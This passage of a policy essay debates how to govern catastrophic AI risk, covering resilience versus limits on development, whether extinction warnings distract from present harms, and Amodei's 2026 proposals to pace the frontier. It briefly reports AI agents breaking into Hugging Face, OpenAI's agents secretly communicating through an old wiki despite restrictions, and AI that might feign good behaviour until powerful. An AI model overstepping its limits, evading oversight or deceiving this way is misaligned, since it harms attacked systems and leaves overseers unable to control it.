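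*N* ≈ 1 / (*ε*<sup>2</sup>)<sup>2</sup> = 1 / 0.01<sup>4</sup> = 100,000,000

Nobody will ever make a hundred million forecasts, so a habit of exaggerating rare disasters would go unnoticed.

This is a strong argument against treating Evan Hubinger's 10 percent as a measurement, but it does not show that the risk is small. Even a 0.38 percent risk to 8 billion people means about 30 million expected deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that this figure may also be a vast overestimate. But their own prediction that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk has no past cases or theory to support it either.

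*AI as Normal Technology* calls the danger of a catastrophically disobedient AI "speculative", meaning that research might show the true risk is zero. Its example is the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until further measurements settled the question. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want governments to fund research and collect evidence of how AI fails in use. But astronomers could wait for better measurements because nobody was making a collision more likely. AI companies keep building more capable systems while researchers try to find out how dangerous they are.

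### Fewer builders, bigger failures

Narayanan and Kapoor use "nonproliferation", a term from nuclear policy, for measures that limit how many people can obtain powerful AI, such as export controls on chips, licences to build large models and bans on publishing a model's weights. They doubt these measures can last. The methods are widely known and the cost of training keeps falling, so a government would have to monitor more and more places and use increasingly harsh powers to enforce the same limit.

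Advocates of resilience think limits on AI development would do harm even if they worked. When thousands of services run on one company's model, a flaw in that model affects all of them. Computer worms spread widely in the 2000s because so many machines ran Microsoft Windows. Restriction would also leave only a few companies' researchers with the deep access that safety research needs. And a society that had relied on keeping models scarce would have few other defenses if someone stole one.

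In 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including those it employed, from its two most capable models. Within hours, the company had disabled the models for every customer, none of whom had a say. Weyl, Evans and White, in *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade*, cite this as a sign that institutions cannot keep up with the technology. It also shows that a few people can cut off everyone's access at once.

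Narayanan and Kapoor do not think a compromise can satisfy both those who fear superintelligence and those who fear concentrated power. Publishing models helps defenders and weakens monopolies, but it could also put a superintelligence beyond anyone's control. So they separate measures that help however AI develops, such as incident reporting, whistleblower protection and more technical expertise in government, from those that help only if AI turns out to be a normal technology. They recommend open models and competing regulators "cautiously", and want governments to be ready to change course.

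### Two ways to stop a phishing attack

Suppose a criminal uses AI to break into a hospital's computers. The AI finds employees on social media, writes each of them a convincing email that links to a fake login page, and tries the passwords they enter. The model receives nothing that distinguishes the criminal's request for a persuasive email from a marketing department's, because only the criminal's own software connects the steps. A rule strict enough to block the criminal's request would therefore also block the marketing department's.

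The hospital has other defences. Its mail filter can catch suspicious messages, and its login system can ask for a physical key as well as a password. In the invented figures below, the filter stops 95 percent of the emails, and the key stops four out of five thieves who have a password. AI lets criminals send ten times as many emails and fool 20 percent of the staff who receive one, up from 10 percent.

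| Situation | Emails sent | Past the filter | Passwords stolen | Accounts broken into |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 1,000 | 50 | 5 | 1 |
| With AI, same defences | 10,000 | 500 | 100 | 20 |
| With AI, limits on models prevent half the emails | 5,000 | 250 | 50 | 10 |
| With AI, filter stops 99.75 percent | 10,000 | 25 | 5 | 1 |

Other figures could make the limits on models look better, but the filter would still work whether the sender is a person, a criminal's AI or an agent that has escaped from a laboratory, so the hospital can justify buying it without an opinion on superintelligence. Narayanan and Kapoor apply the same reasoning to biological weapons. They would screen people who order dangerous materials instead of trying to keep the relevant knowledge out of models.

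Restricting AI models can also deprive defenders of useful tools. Google has added language models to the tools it uses to find flaws in open-source software before attackers do. A model trained to be useless at finding flaws could not help with this, but a determined attacker could still train one that finds them.

But the table also shows that leaving defences unchanged is dangerous, since they would let in twenty times as many thieves. The two approaches also work together, and with both the limits and the better filter, the hospital could expect one break-in for every two attacks of this size. The argument for choosing hardening alone therefore depends on how serious the drawbacks of the limits would be.

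### Restrictions that citizens can reasonably reject

Controlling development also has a political drawback. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom because of "controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject". They report that many scholars who opposed California's 2024 AI safety bill thought the government was exceeding its authority, because the case for the bill depended on premises those scholars did not share. If a legislature banned open models to prevent human extinction, and a clinic that ran one on its own computers asked for the evidence, the legislature could offer little more than a survey of researchers' guesses.

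A catastrophe is also the usual justification for emergency powers. Officials who believe that one secret training run could kill everyone have a reason to inspect private computers, withhold what they find and act before a parliament can debate. They can also say that the danger is too great to let the powers lapse. Even if an elected body approved the first measures, citizens might find it hard to challenge later ones. Libertarian critics of Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar's bill share this distrust of sweeping bans.

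The principle is a stronger objection to a ban on open models, which limits what millions of people may do with their own machines, than to a limit on the largest training runs, which affects a handful of companies and restricts an activity that may endanger everyone else. A state that allows those runs is also acting on a disputed belief, because reasonable people reject the claim that the runs are safe. The people exposed to the risk have not agreed to it, as noted in the consent argument.

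Resilience also gives the public a different kind of power from the one most advocates of democratic control want. On the ladder of control, the 2025 essay accepts disclosure and laws about how people use AI, but rejects licences to build it. Hospitals, schools and local regulators could decide how to use a model or protect themselves from it, but not whether a company should train the next one.

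### What changed in 2026

The corrections came in two essays. On 14 September, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) responded to the break-in at Hugging Face and similar cases in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*. On 10 November, they and Rishi Bommasani announced a research organisation, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes its outlook.

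| Question | April 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| When does AI become dangerous? | Mainly when people put it to use | Also while companies develop and test it (September) |
| Will companies take basic precautions? | Mostly, because badly controlled AI is bad business | The earlier essay was too confident (September) |
| Whom does AI help in cyberattacks? | Usually the defender | Capable agents may tip the balance towards attackers (September) |
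| Could AI rapidly improve itself? | They rejected forecasts of a sudden takeoff | They take the prospect seriously and plan to measure it (November) |
| What about limits on who may build AI? | Governments should reject them | Society needs defences that go beyond them (November) |

The last change may be only in tone, since Kapoor and colleagues still expect highly capable models to be widely available and think that people and organisations, more than capabilities, will set the pace of change. Resilience remains central to their programme, and they call it the most neglected defence. But they now put more weight on reforming institutions, which they believe need serious change as well as protection.

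They take self-improving AI seriously but do not think it has arrived. They asked AI agents to do open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers "unambiguously rejected" the resulting papers. They see a widening gap between AI's performance on this kind of work and its performance on tasks whose answers a computer can check.

Kapoor and colleagues accuse some of the industry's fiercest critics of wrongly assuming, as its chief executives do, that a superintelligence would overcome every obstacle in society, so that only the speed of its development matters. This is unfair to critics who want a slower pace because institutions are slow. Kapoor and colleagues themselves grant in their essay that slowing change "can buy valuable time".

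The September corrections matter more for democratic control. Kapoor and Narayanan now want AI companies to be liable for what their agents do, and they want standards for how the companies organise themselves internally, as a way to "pace the frontier". Most of these measures would apply inside the developer, before any hospital or bank had to defend itself. They would give the public some control over development, though not a veto over new models. The 2025 essay had largely left development to the market.

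### Harm that leaves no chance to recover

Olle Häggström and others who want developers to prove their systems safe can use the unreliability of forecasts to support their own position. If nobody can say whether the chance of extinction is 1 in 10 or 1 in 10 million, developers can't either, and ignorance is a poor reason to go ahead. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict freedom. Each side chooses a default and asks the other to justify departing from it. The case for putting the burden on developers is stronger when a mistake would be irreversible, and much weaker for a chatbot that gives bad tax advice.

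Narayanan and Kapoor's idea of resilience includes measures that stop a shock from doing harm, as well as the capacity to recover from it. Nobody would be left to recover from extinction, so only the preventive measures could help against it. For example, a laboratory that refuses to make a dangerous virus prevents the epidemic. But such defences guard only the routes people have thought of, and a superintelligence might find another.

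Narayanan and Kapoor reply that a system would have to earn trust with small tasks before anyone gave it power over large ones. If a robot stole paperclips because its owner had asked for them quickly, no one would ever let it run a factory. A smarter system might behave well only until it had enough power to misbehave. Narayanan and Kapoor regard such deception as an engineering problem and expect better AI to help detect it. They may be right, but their answer assumes that companies will look for deception and act on it. In September, they conceded that they had relied too much on companies to take simpler precautions.

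Kapoor and Narayanan find more support for resilience in the rogue agents of 2026, which revealed themselves while they were still bad at hiding their tracks and far from able to cause serious harm. If later systems develop as gradually, they argue, society will get warnings in time. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Andrea Miotti (2026) of the campaign group ControlAI argues that governments should act now "instead of waiting for another warning shot". The warnings of 2026 also came late, since Anthropic did not notice its own models' break-ins for months.

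Gabe and Shimi (2026), in *The Destabilising Effect of Technology*, doubt that society can still absorb such shocks reliably. They argue that a new technology makes destruction easier before it makes protection easier, because destroying is simpler than building, and that laws and customs then have to catch up. They give social media and industrial junk food as examples of harms that institutions failed to contain. Both harms developed over years in full view of the authorities, which suggests that defences against a faster technology could also fail. These failures are also a reason to repair the institutions, as Kapoor and colleagues propose.

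If governments leave development alone, a few companies will decide for everyone. In August OpenAI announced that it could no longer rule out "critical" hacking abilities, the highest rating on its own risk scale, in one of its models. Shortly afterwards, Bilge (2026), in *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI*, cited a *Financial Times* report that the company had dismantled the team responsible for judging such ratings. Any company can reorganise its staff, but the public had no other body with the authority to make the judgement. Resilience would help the public live with the company's decision but would give them no say in it.

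### The attacks of 2026

Events in 2026 partly support the case for resilience. According to Kapoor and Narayanan, most cybersecurity specialists blamed the break-ins by AI agents on companies that had skipped basic precautions, and did not think AI had reached a new milestone in hacking. If the specialists are right, those precautions would prevent most such attacks, whatever anyone believes about superintelligence.

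Good practice prevents attacks only where people follow it, and OpenAI had not followed it, even though it knew better than most what its agents could do. During tests, its agents also used an old wiki website to communicate with one another, despite restrictions on doing so. Kapoor and Narayanan think agents may soon make attacks of this kind widespread. They are not certain, but they consider the evidence strong enough to call for urgent action.

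The break-in at Hugging Face does not clearly support either policy. The target was slow to notice, and a licensing system would not have helped by itself, since OpenAI would surely have been among the first to get a licence. Kapoor and Narayanan believe that known methods of controlling agents would have prevented the attack if OpenAI had used them. They agree with security specialists that the company was careless, but they do not think these methods will contain more capable agents without much more research. The case therefore supports rules on how developers run their tests, which advocates of licensing could write into a licence and Kapoor and Narayanan into a standard.

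Hardening targets quickly has its own dangers. Zvi (2026), in *AI #195*, sardonically noted that the explanations offered for a run of technical failures in mid-November included systems overloaded by AI and rushed repairs. Delaying a security update leaves an organisation exposed to attack, but installing it untested may bring down the organisation's own service.

The defenders may also have less time than the 2025 essay implied when it predicted that AI would continue to spread slowly wherever failure is dangerous. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) warned on 3 December that AI was rapidly becoming integral to the core functioning of US critical infrastructure, such as power and water, and that adoption was outpacing the ability to guard against the risks. If so, resilience also requires some control over adoption, because an operator that installs AI faster than it can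 secure it increases the damage that the next attack could do.

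## Whether extinction warnings displace present harms or serve AI companies

Debating superintelligence and securing hospitals and power grids both take money and legislative time. In June 2023, a few weeks after the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a statement on the risk of extinction, the editors of *Nature* urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", as *Big bang, low bar* recounts. They were making the distraction claim, which holds that attention to existential risk reduces attention to present harms. Critics often add that AI companies spread the warnings because they profit from them. Either charge could be true without the other, because a company's motive for giving a warning doesn't determine whether the warning draws attention away from other problems.

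Attention can mean what people worry about, what the media cover, what funders pay for or what legislators spend their time on. A person can become more worried about two dangers at once, but a committee that spends a morning on superintelligence has less time for hiring software. Evidence about one kind of attention is therefore only weak evidence about the others.

The claim also depends on several causal steps, which Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) set out in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. Critics say that talk of extinction increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate the policy debate, leads companies to discuss only future risks, and leads politicians to write bills for future systems. For each effect, critics have to show that it exists, that the warnings caused it, and that it took attention away from present harms.

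In the case of investment, funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion, while warnings of extinction were spreading. But ChatGPT could explain both, because it attracted investors and alarmed researchers. Some of the new money could also have paid for work on present harms such as bias. Swoboda and colleagues find similar gaps in the argument for the other three cases and conclude that the distraction claim is largely unsupported. Risto Uuk, a co-author, works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter. The analysis shows that critics have not proved the claim, but the claim could still be true.

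### What frightening headlines do to other worries

The best evidence about individuals comes from three online experiments by Hoes and Gilardi (2025), political scientists at the University of Zurich, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They recruited 10,800 participants, none of whom took part twice: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

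Each experiment had four groups. One read five headlines, each with a few lines of text below it, about AI as a threat to humanity's survival. A second read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, and a third about AI's benefits. The control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times*, so that only the content would differ between groups.

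Participants then rated existential risks, present harms and benefits. In February, Hoes and Gilardi asked whether AI would cause each outcome or be capable of causing it. They realised that this question mixed up how likely an outcome was with how bad it would be. In May they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be, and in June they asked all three questions.

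The headlines about catastrophe raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause one by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and 0.25 in June, or 6 to 7 percent of the distance between the lowest and highest answers. If the headlines distracted individuals from present harms, they should also have lowered people's ratings of those harms.

| Rating of present harms | Change when first tested | Change in June 2024 |
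|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 (February) | +0.12, not significant after correction |
| Their likelihood (1 to 10) | +0.36, not significant after correction (May) | +0.07, not significant |
| Their impact (1 to 10) | −0.42, borderline after correction (May) | +0.11, not significant |

The correction is necessary because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. At the usual 5 percent threshold, three or four of them would probably have looked true by chance even if all were false. After the correction, the only clear change in the table is the rise of 0.18 in February, which is evidence against the distraction claim.

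Only the fall of 0.42 in May supports it. After correction, its *p*-value was 0.051, just above the threshold for significance. The larger June experiment did not reproduce the fall. The June figures imply a 95 percent confidence interval from a fall of about 0.2 to a rise of about 0.4, so a fall as big as May's is unlikely. However, the designs differed, because each participant rated one statement of each kind in May and all of the statements in June.

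In every group, people thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so, but they rated the impact of both about equally. These ratings are consistent with *From catastrophic to concrete*, a paper on communicating AI risk, which argues that extinction messages have not produced lasting public mobilisation and that harms close to people's own lives raise more concern.

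The experiments measured what individuals worry about just after reading five headlines, not the effect of years of such headlines or the response of a newspaper, a foundation or a parliament. Participants could also rate every danger highly, whereas an institution has to choose among them. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Emma Hoes described the result in more cautious terms than the paper's title, saying that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems".

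### Public interest and research money

Evidence about institutions is weaker because researchers can't randomly assign institutions such as foundations to read extinction warnings. Swoboda and colleagues rely on a 2023 review that compared policy, internet searches and grants before and after the extinction warnings that spring. Its author works in AI governance and is closer to the people who worry about extinction, but acknowledges this and calls each piece of evidence weak on its own.

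Google searches for "algorithmic bias" and "AI ethics" rose after the warnings. People searched for Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and other critics of the industry about as often as before, or more often, and several of these critics gained Twitter followers faster. These figures measure public interest rather than press coverage, so newspapers could still have given critics less space.

The review also tried to estimate the effect of the warnings using a statistical model that controlled for general interest in AI. A rise of one standard deviation in searches about existential risk was associated with a rise of 0.3 in searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased software, and a fall of 0.3 in searches for "copyright". Most of the other effects were too small to distinguish from zero. Copyright infringement is one of the present harms that artists complain about,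 so the fall gives some support to the distraction claim, although people also search for "copyright" for reasons unrelated to AI. Searches for the word rose overall during the period, and if the model is right, they would have risen further without the warnings. But the model assumes that nothing else affected both kinds of search, which would be false if, for example, a television interview that discussed both extinction and copyright prompted people to search for both.

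Grants to critics of the industry also grew. In 2021, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years, or about $114,000 a year. In August 2023, it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, or about $443,000 a year. Its support for Gebru's Distributed AI Research Institute rose from about $333,000 a year to $550,000. On 1 November 2023, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on present harms.

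This rules out a collapse in funding in 2023, but not some displacement. For example, a foundation that would otherwise have doubled a $1 million grant might have raised it only to $1.5 million because it had also become interested in extinction. The recipient would have received 50% more than before, but $500,000 less than it would have without the warnings. Foundations also take months to decide on grants, so a debate in the spring might not affect funding until the following year.

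### Legislative time and official documents

AlgorithmWatch thinks extinction warnings drew governments' attention away from present harms. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, compares official documents from before and after 2023 and writes that US government documents from 2016 and European Commission documents from 2021 did not list the collapse of society among AI's risks. In September 2023, Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, repeated the extinction statement that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had signed in May. Seconds later, she praised the voluntary rules AI companies had agreed to in the United States. A few months later, according to Kayser-Bril, she pushed to weaken much of the AI Act, the European Union's main AI law.

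The comparison shows that a warning moved from an open letter into a major political speech within four months, but it is weaker evidence about what came before. The White House's main report on AI, from October 2016, had already mentioned that superintelligent machines might leave humans extinct, though it concluded that such concerns should have little effect on current policy. Officials therefore came to take an existing idea more seriously.

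Kayser-Bril's evidence is weakest on whether extinction warnings weakened the AI Act. Von der Leyen may have wanted a lighter Act because European companies and governments feared falling behind, which would have been a reason to weaken it even without the warnings. In the same speech, she urged lawmakers to adopt the Act as soon as possible. To show that the warnings weakened it, someone would have to trace particular amendments to people who cited extinction as their reason.

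Evidence from other cases in the same period is mixed. At Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, three of the four roundtables on risk covered subjects related to existential risk, and one covered democracy, civil rights and fairness. The organisers said other bodies were already dealing with present harms. Swoboda and colleagues compare this to a climate summit that discusses global warming and leaves habitat loss to others. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued days before the summit, covered bias, fraud and job losses as well as larger dangers. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk. California still passed laws on present harms, but legislators might have done more about them in a year without talk of extinction.

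A better test would be to count hearings, staff and drafting time in several legislatures and check whether work on present harms fell where extinction warnings became prominent. Without such a test, it is reasonable to doubt that the warnings make individuals care less about present harms and to keep an open mind about their effect on institutions. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*. They treat Hoes and Gilardi's result as evidence against the claim that the warnings distract individuals, but consider the effects on funding, agenda-setting and regulators' attention unsettled.

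### Why a company might want people to be afraid

Cigarette makers responded to evidence that smoking causes cancer by asking for more research. Kayser-Bril thinks AI executives have a new strategy of directing attention to a future catastrophe, so that discrimination and deepfakes seem small and only the makers of AI seem able to control it. He thinks they probably noticed that the story worked and kept telling it, rather than planning it at a secret meeting.

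Swoboda and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion from similar history. Tobacco and energy companies played down the dangers of their products, so a company that emphasizes them is not doing what companies usually do for commercial reasons. This history makes a purely commercial explanation less likely but does not rule it out, because AI companies sell powerful systems, and warning about a system's dangers also advertises its power.

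Warnings that AI could outwit humanity can also promote it, an effect known as criti-hype. An office manager, for example, may reason that a system that clever can handle invoices. Anthropic was preparing to tell investors in 2026 that it could compete for a market worth $30 trillion, a figure that makes sense only if AI can do a large part of the world's work. But someone who sincerely believes AI will become that capable would expect both the revenue and the danger, so finding the sales pitch and the warning together does not show that either is false.

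Regulatory capture, in which regulation serves the firms it is meant to restrain, works through costs that large firms can bear more easily than small ones. Suppose a safety law requires an audit that costs $10 million. A company with annual revenue of $50 billion would spend 0.02 percent of it on the audit, while a start-up with revenue of $20 million would spend half. The larger company could support the law out of concern for safety and still benefit from the burden on its smaller rivals. Legislators can remove much of this advantage by exempting small developers, so whether a company supports such exemptions is a useful clue to its motives.

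### Amodei's September essay and the charge of a cartel

The accusation became more specific in September 2026, when Dario Amodei called for rivals to coordinate. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that two things had changed his mind about speed. One was that AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI had made progress drastically faster since about the summer. The other was the break-in at Hugging Face, which convinced him that more capable agents with the same faults could do catastrophic damage. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of such agents could take over the internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

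Amodei proposed three steps. Every frontier company would admit outside evaluators, which Anthropic promised to do whether or not others followed. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Their governments would then try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments. Amodei did not want to stop training. He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when researchers could not learn much about alignment from the weak models available, but that "even an extra year or two" could now greatly reduce the danger.

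The agreement between companies is the contentious part. Competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to restrict what they develop or sell, and Amodei acknowledged that some useful forms of coordination would "require government support". Wimbish and Dayen called the plan "cartelization" and cited reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were already setting up a body to regulate themselves. They suggested that the real reason for a slowdown might be financial, since OpenAI and Anthropic were spending heavily. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the industry's request for an exemption from competition law "a ruse" but also proposed a way to organise talks about safety.

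A slower race could be more profitable. Suppose a new model costs $10 billion to develop and brings in $1.5 billion a month until a rival overtakes it. If a rival overtakes it after six months, the model brings in $9 billion and the company loses $1 billion. If the companies agree to slow down and this takes nine months, the model brings in $13.5 billion and the company makes $3.5 billion in profit. The extra three months would also give safety researchers more time to test the next model.

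Amodei wrote in the essay that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A critic can read this as an admission that the warnings serve AI companies. It also accurately describes the problem, since a company that slows down alone loses customers to one that does not. The 1,386 employees who eventually signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) gave the same reason for wanting government help, though most of them do not set their companies' prices.

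The terms of an agreement are better evidence of whether it would serve AI companies than the motives of the people who asked for it. An agreement would be difficult to use as a cartel if it covered only the training of frontier models, was supervised by a public agency and expired unless the agency renewed it. If it instead let the largest companies meet in private, decide who could join and discuss when to release products, it would be easy to misuse, however worried its founders were about the risks of AI.

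### Warnings from outside the companies

The writer Scott Alexander replied in October that the theories about company motives are "clearly false" (*AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, 2026). He argues that experts with no stake in the large companies are just as concerned, and that the executives who give warnings were giving the same ones before they had companies. He also thinks the alleged plots would be "incredibly dumb" business plans.

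For expert opinion, he relies on the 2024 round of a survey led by Katja Grace. She and her colleagues questioned 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at major AI conferences, most of them academics with no company ties. More than half saw at least a 10 percent chance that AI would wipe out humanity or permanently strip it of power. Of all respondents, 72 percent wanted safety research prioritized more.

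*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that in the 2023 round, which had 2,778 participants, the 1,321 who answered one version of the question gave a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent. The mean was much higher because a minority gave very large figures. The rise in the median from 5 to 10 percent does not necessarily show growing alarm, because two wordings of the question had already produced those medians in 2022.

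Surveys can also attract people who already care about the subject. The audience at the public event at Harvard University gave a median estimate of about 50 percent before it began, ten times the researchers' figure. Grace's sample is much broader, and she has defended her methods in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. Still, the survey establishes that many researchers are worried without showing whether their worry is justified.

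An earlier round of the survey supports Alexander's argument better than the one he cites. Grace first ran it in 2016, and the typical respondent gave a 5 percent chance of outcomes such as human extinction if AI reached human level. That was five years before Anthropic's founding and six years before ChatGPT's release, so company marketing in the 2020s cannot have created researchers' belief in this risk.

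Alexander also points to the three scientists who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning. Two of them, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, have campaigned about the danger since 2023, and Bengio did not work for a major AI company. The third, Yann LeCun, is not worried and runs an AI company worth $3 billion. Several former employees gave up money to speak. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, although he stood to lose $2 million in shares.

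Former employees are less independent of the companies than academics are. Many of them have worked together, read the same forums and absorbed the same arguments, so a dozen resignations count as fewer than a dozen independent judgments. Gebru and colleagues would add that academics may also depend on Silicon Valley's money. But shared ideas and research grants are a different explanation for the warnings than a deliberate effort to sell software.

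Alexander's evidence about the executives concerns Amodei. A transcript from October 2013, when Amodei did not work in the technology industry, records him discussing the danger of superintelligence with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the subject. In a 2017 podcast, while working at OpenAI, he said he worried about an arms race between companies and hoped they could cooperate. That year he hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, who suggested that AI laboratories form a coalition and eventually work with an international body similar to NATO. Hedley later told *The New Yorker* that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, kept asking how the company would raise more money and win.

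So Amodei did not invent the fear of AI catastrophe, or the idea of coordination, to protect Anthropic's revenue in 2026. But he has wanted rivals to cooperate since 2017, and he may since have come to sincerely prefer the form of cooperation that suits his own company.

### Whether the companies act on their warnings

In a second essay, published on 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the start of its next model's main training by at least six weeks, from November to January (reprinted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). He wrote that no incident had prompted the delay, and that the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft. Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, not to use any new frontier model for research on more capable AI for 14 days after training it. Amodei wanted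 the law to require a longer wait, initially 60 to 90 days.

Forecasters soon estimated how much delay these measures would cause. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, used a model of AI progress built by his organisation, the AI Futures Project. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same model to estimate the delay to superintelligence, so the two sets of figures are not independent.

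| Measure | Milestone | Estimated delay | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week training delay | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
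| 60-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |

The effects are small because Anthropic's staff can keep improving their methods while they wait to start a training run, and during a waiting period they can use the previous model, which is only slightly worse. The shorter period Amodei had asked for in September was a year. Lifland thinks his figure for the training delay is a little too low, but the 14-day wait would still provide only about a tenth of that year, and a 60-day wait about a third.

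Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares Anthropic to a car travelling at 90 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In September he thought Amodei was proposing to slow to about 50. After reading the second essay, he revised that figure to 85. He thinks the driver should stop.

These estimates measure how useful the delay is, not how much the company gives up. Amodei wrote that US frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead of its nearest rival, a six-week delay would use up almost half its lead, even though the world gained only a few days. A reader of StanislavKrym's post adds that the company is moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety. Such sacrifices are some evidence of sincerity, although outsiders cannot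 check from an announcement alone that training would otherwise have begun in November.

Investors do not seem to have thought the cost was high. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relays a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the news, to $98.85, a week after falling below their initial offering price of $83. Some investors may have expected the delay to impress customers, or legislators to impose the proposed rules on rivals too. We cannot tell from one morning's trading which explanation is right, but it shows that a warning and a voluntary restriction need not hurt a company's owners.

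The companies' positions on binding law are a harder test, because a statute would take the decision away from them. The simplest version of the capture theory predicts that a company will ask for weak federal rules that override stronger state ones and protect it from lawsuits. Zephyr Teachout lists a bar on state enforcement among the industry's requests. Amodei's second essay does not fit this prediction. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as saying that a federal law should be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling" and that compliance should not shield a company from liability. Amodei also wants the government to be able to block releases and even training runs that pose an unacceptable risk.

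Lobbying over the details of a bill is better evidence than these stated positions. In 2024 OpenAI opposed the California bill on catastrophic risk that Newsom later vetoed, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, had signed the extinction statement the year before. Anthropic asked for amendments and then gave the bill cautious support. OpenAI's opposition counts against both the view that the company spread fear in order to be regulated and the view that Altman's signature meant he would accept a law based on the statement.

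In 2024 whistleblowers complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission that OpenAI's employment agreements discouraged people from reporting safety risks to regulators. This also suggests that OpenAI was not eager to advertise danger, since a company that profited from every frightening story would have had little reason to discourage such reports. Altman did postpone OpenAI's sale of shares in September 2026 and cited safety, but OpenAI had large losses and may have had other reasons to wait.

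### Sincere warnings that benefit the speaker

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the political communication scholar Dave Karpf (2026) believes that Amodei means what he writes, but also thinks that all of Amodei's proposals benefit Anthropic and that he will revise them if they get in the company's way. Karpf notes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay selling shares to the public. Much of the dispute, by contrast, treats honesty and self-interest as alternatives.

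The economist Bruce Yandle used the phrase "bootleggers and Baptists" to describe laws that attract both moral and self-interested support. It refers to American bans on Sunday alcohol sales, which Baptists supported for moral reasons and illegal sellers supported because the bans removed their competition. An AI executive can have both motives. Alexander's evidence shows that the moral concern is real, but it does not rule out that business interest influences which rules the executive prefers.

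The distinction affects how the public should respond to the warning. If Amodei were lying about the danger, people could ignore him. If he is sincere but has a stake in the answer, they have reason to take the danger seriously and to get advice about the remedy elsewhere. Similarly, a patient whose surgeon is paid for each operation can get a second opinion from a doctor who will earn nothing from the operation, without having to decide whether the surgeon is honest.

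Karpf's criticism of outside evaluators shows how this applies to AI. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf replies that those supervisors are there because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. If evaluators earned a fifth of that for similar work alongside its staff, many would eventually apply to join the company. If the industry's own funders matched the salaries, the evaluators would depend on the people they were supposed to check. Karpf compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved the energy company Enron's books before Enron collapsed.

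In his second essay, Amodei answers part of this by asking for a law that would make evaluators compulsory at every frontier company. The law would also impose a longer wait than the 14 days Anthropic has chosen for itself, which weakens Karpf's claim that Amodei wants the government to require only what Anthropic already does. But evaluators paid by the industry would still have Arthur Andersen's conflict of interest. A public agency could pay them from a levy on all frontier developers and bar them from working for any of those companies for several years afterwards.

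## Whether the public can judge catastrophic risk

An outside evaluator can report that a model helps people make viruses, but somebody still has to decide how much of that danger to accept. Some people who take catastrophic risk seriously would keep voters out of that decision. They argue that voters do not understand the technology and have little time to learn, and that a public debate could reveal things that terrorists or rival governments want to know. If they are right, the size of the danger supports control by a few experts who can act quickly and keep secrets, which is the opposite of the consent argument's conclusion.

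### The case for guardians

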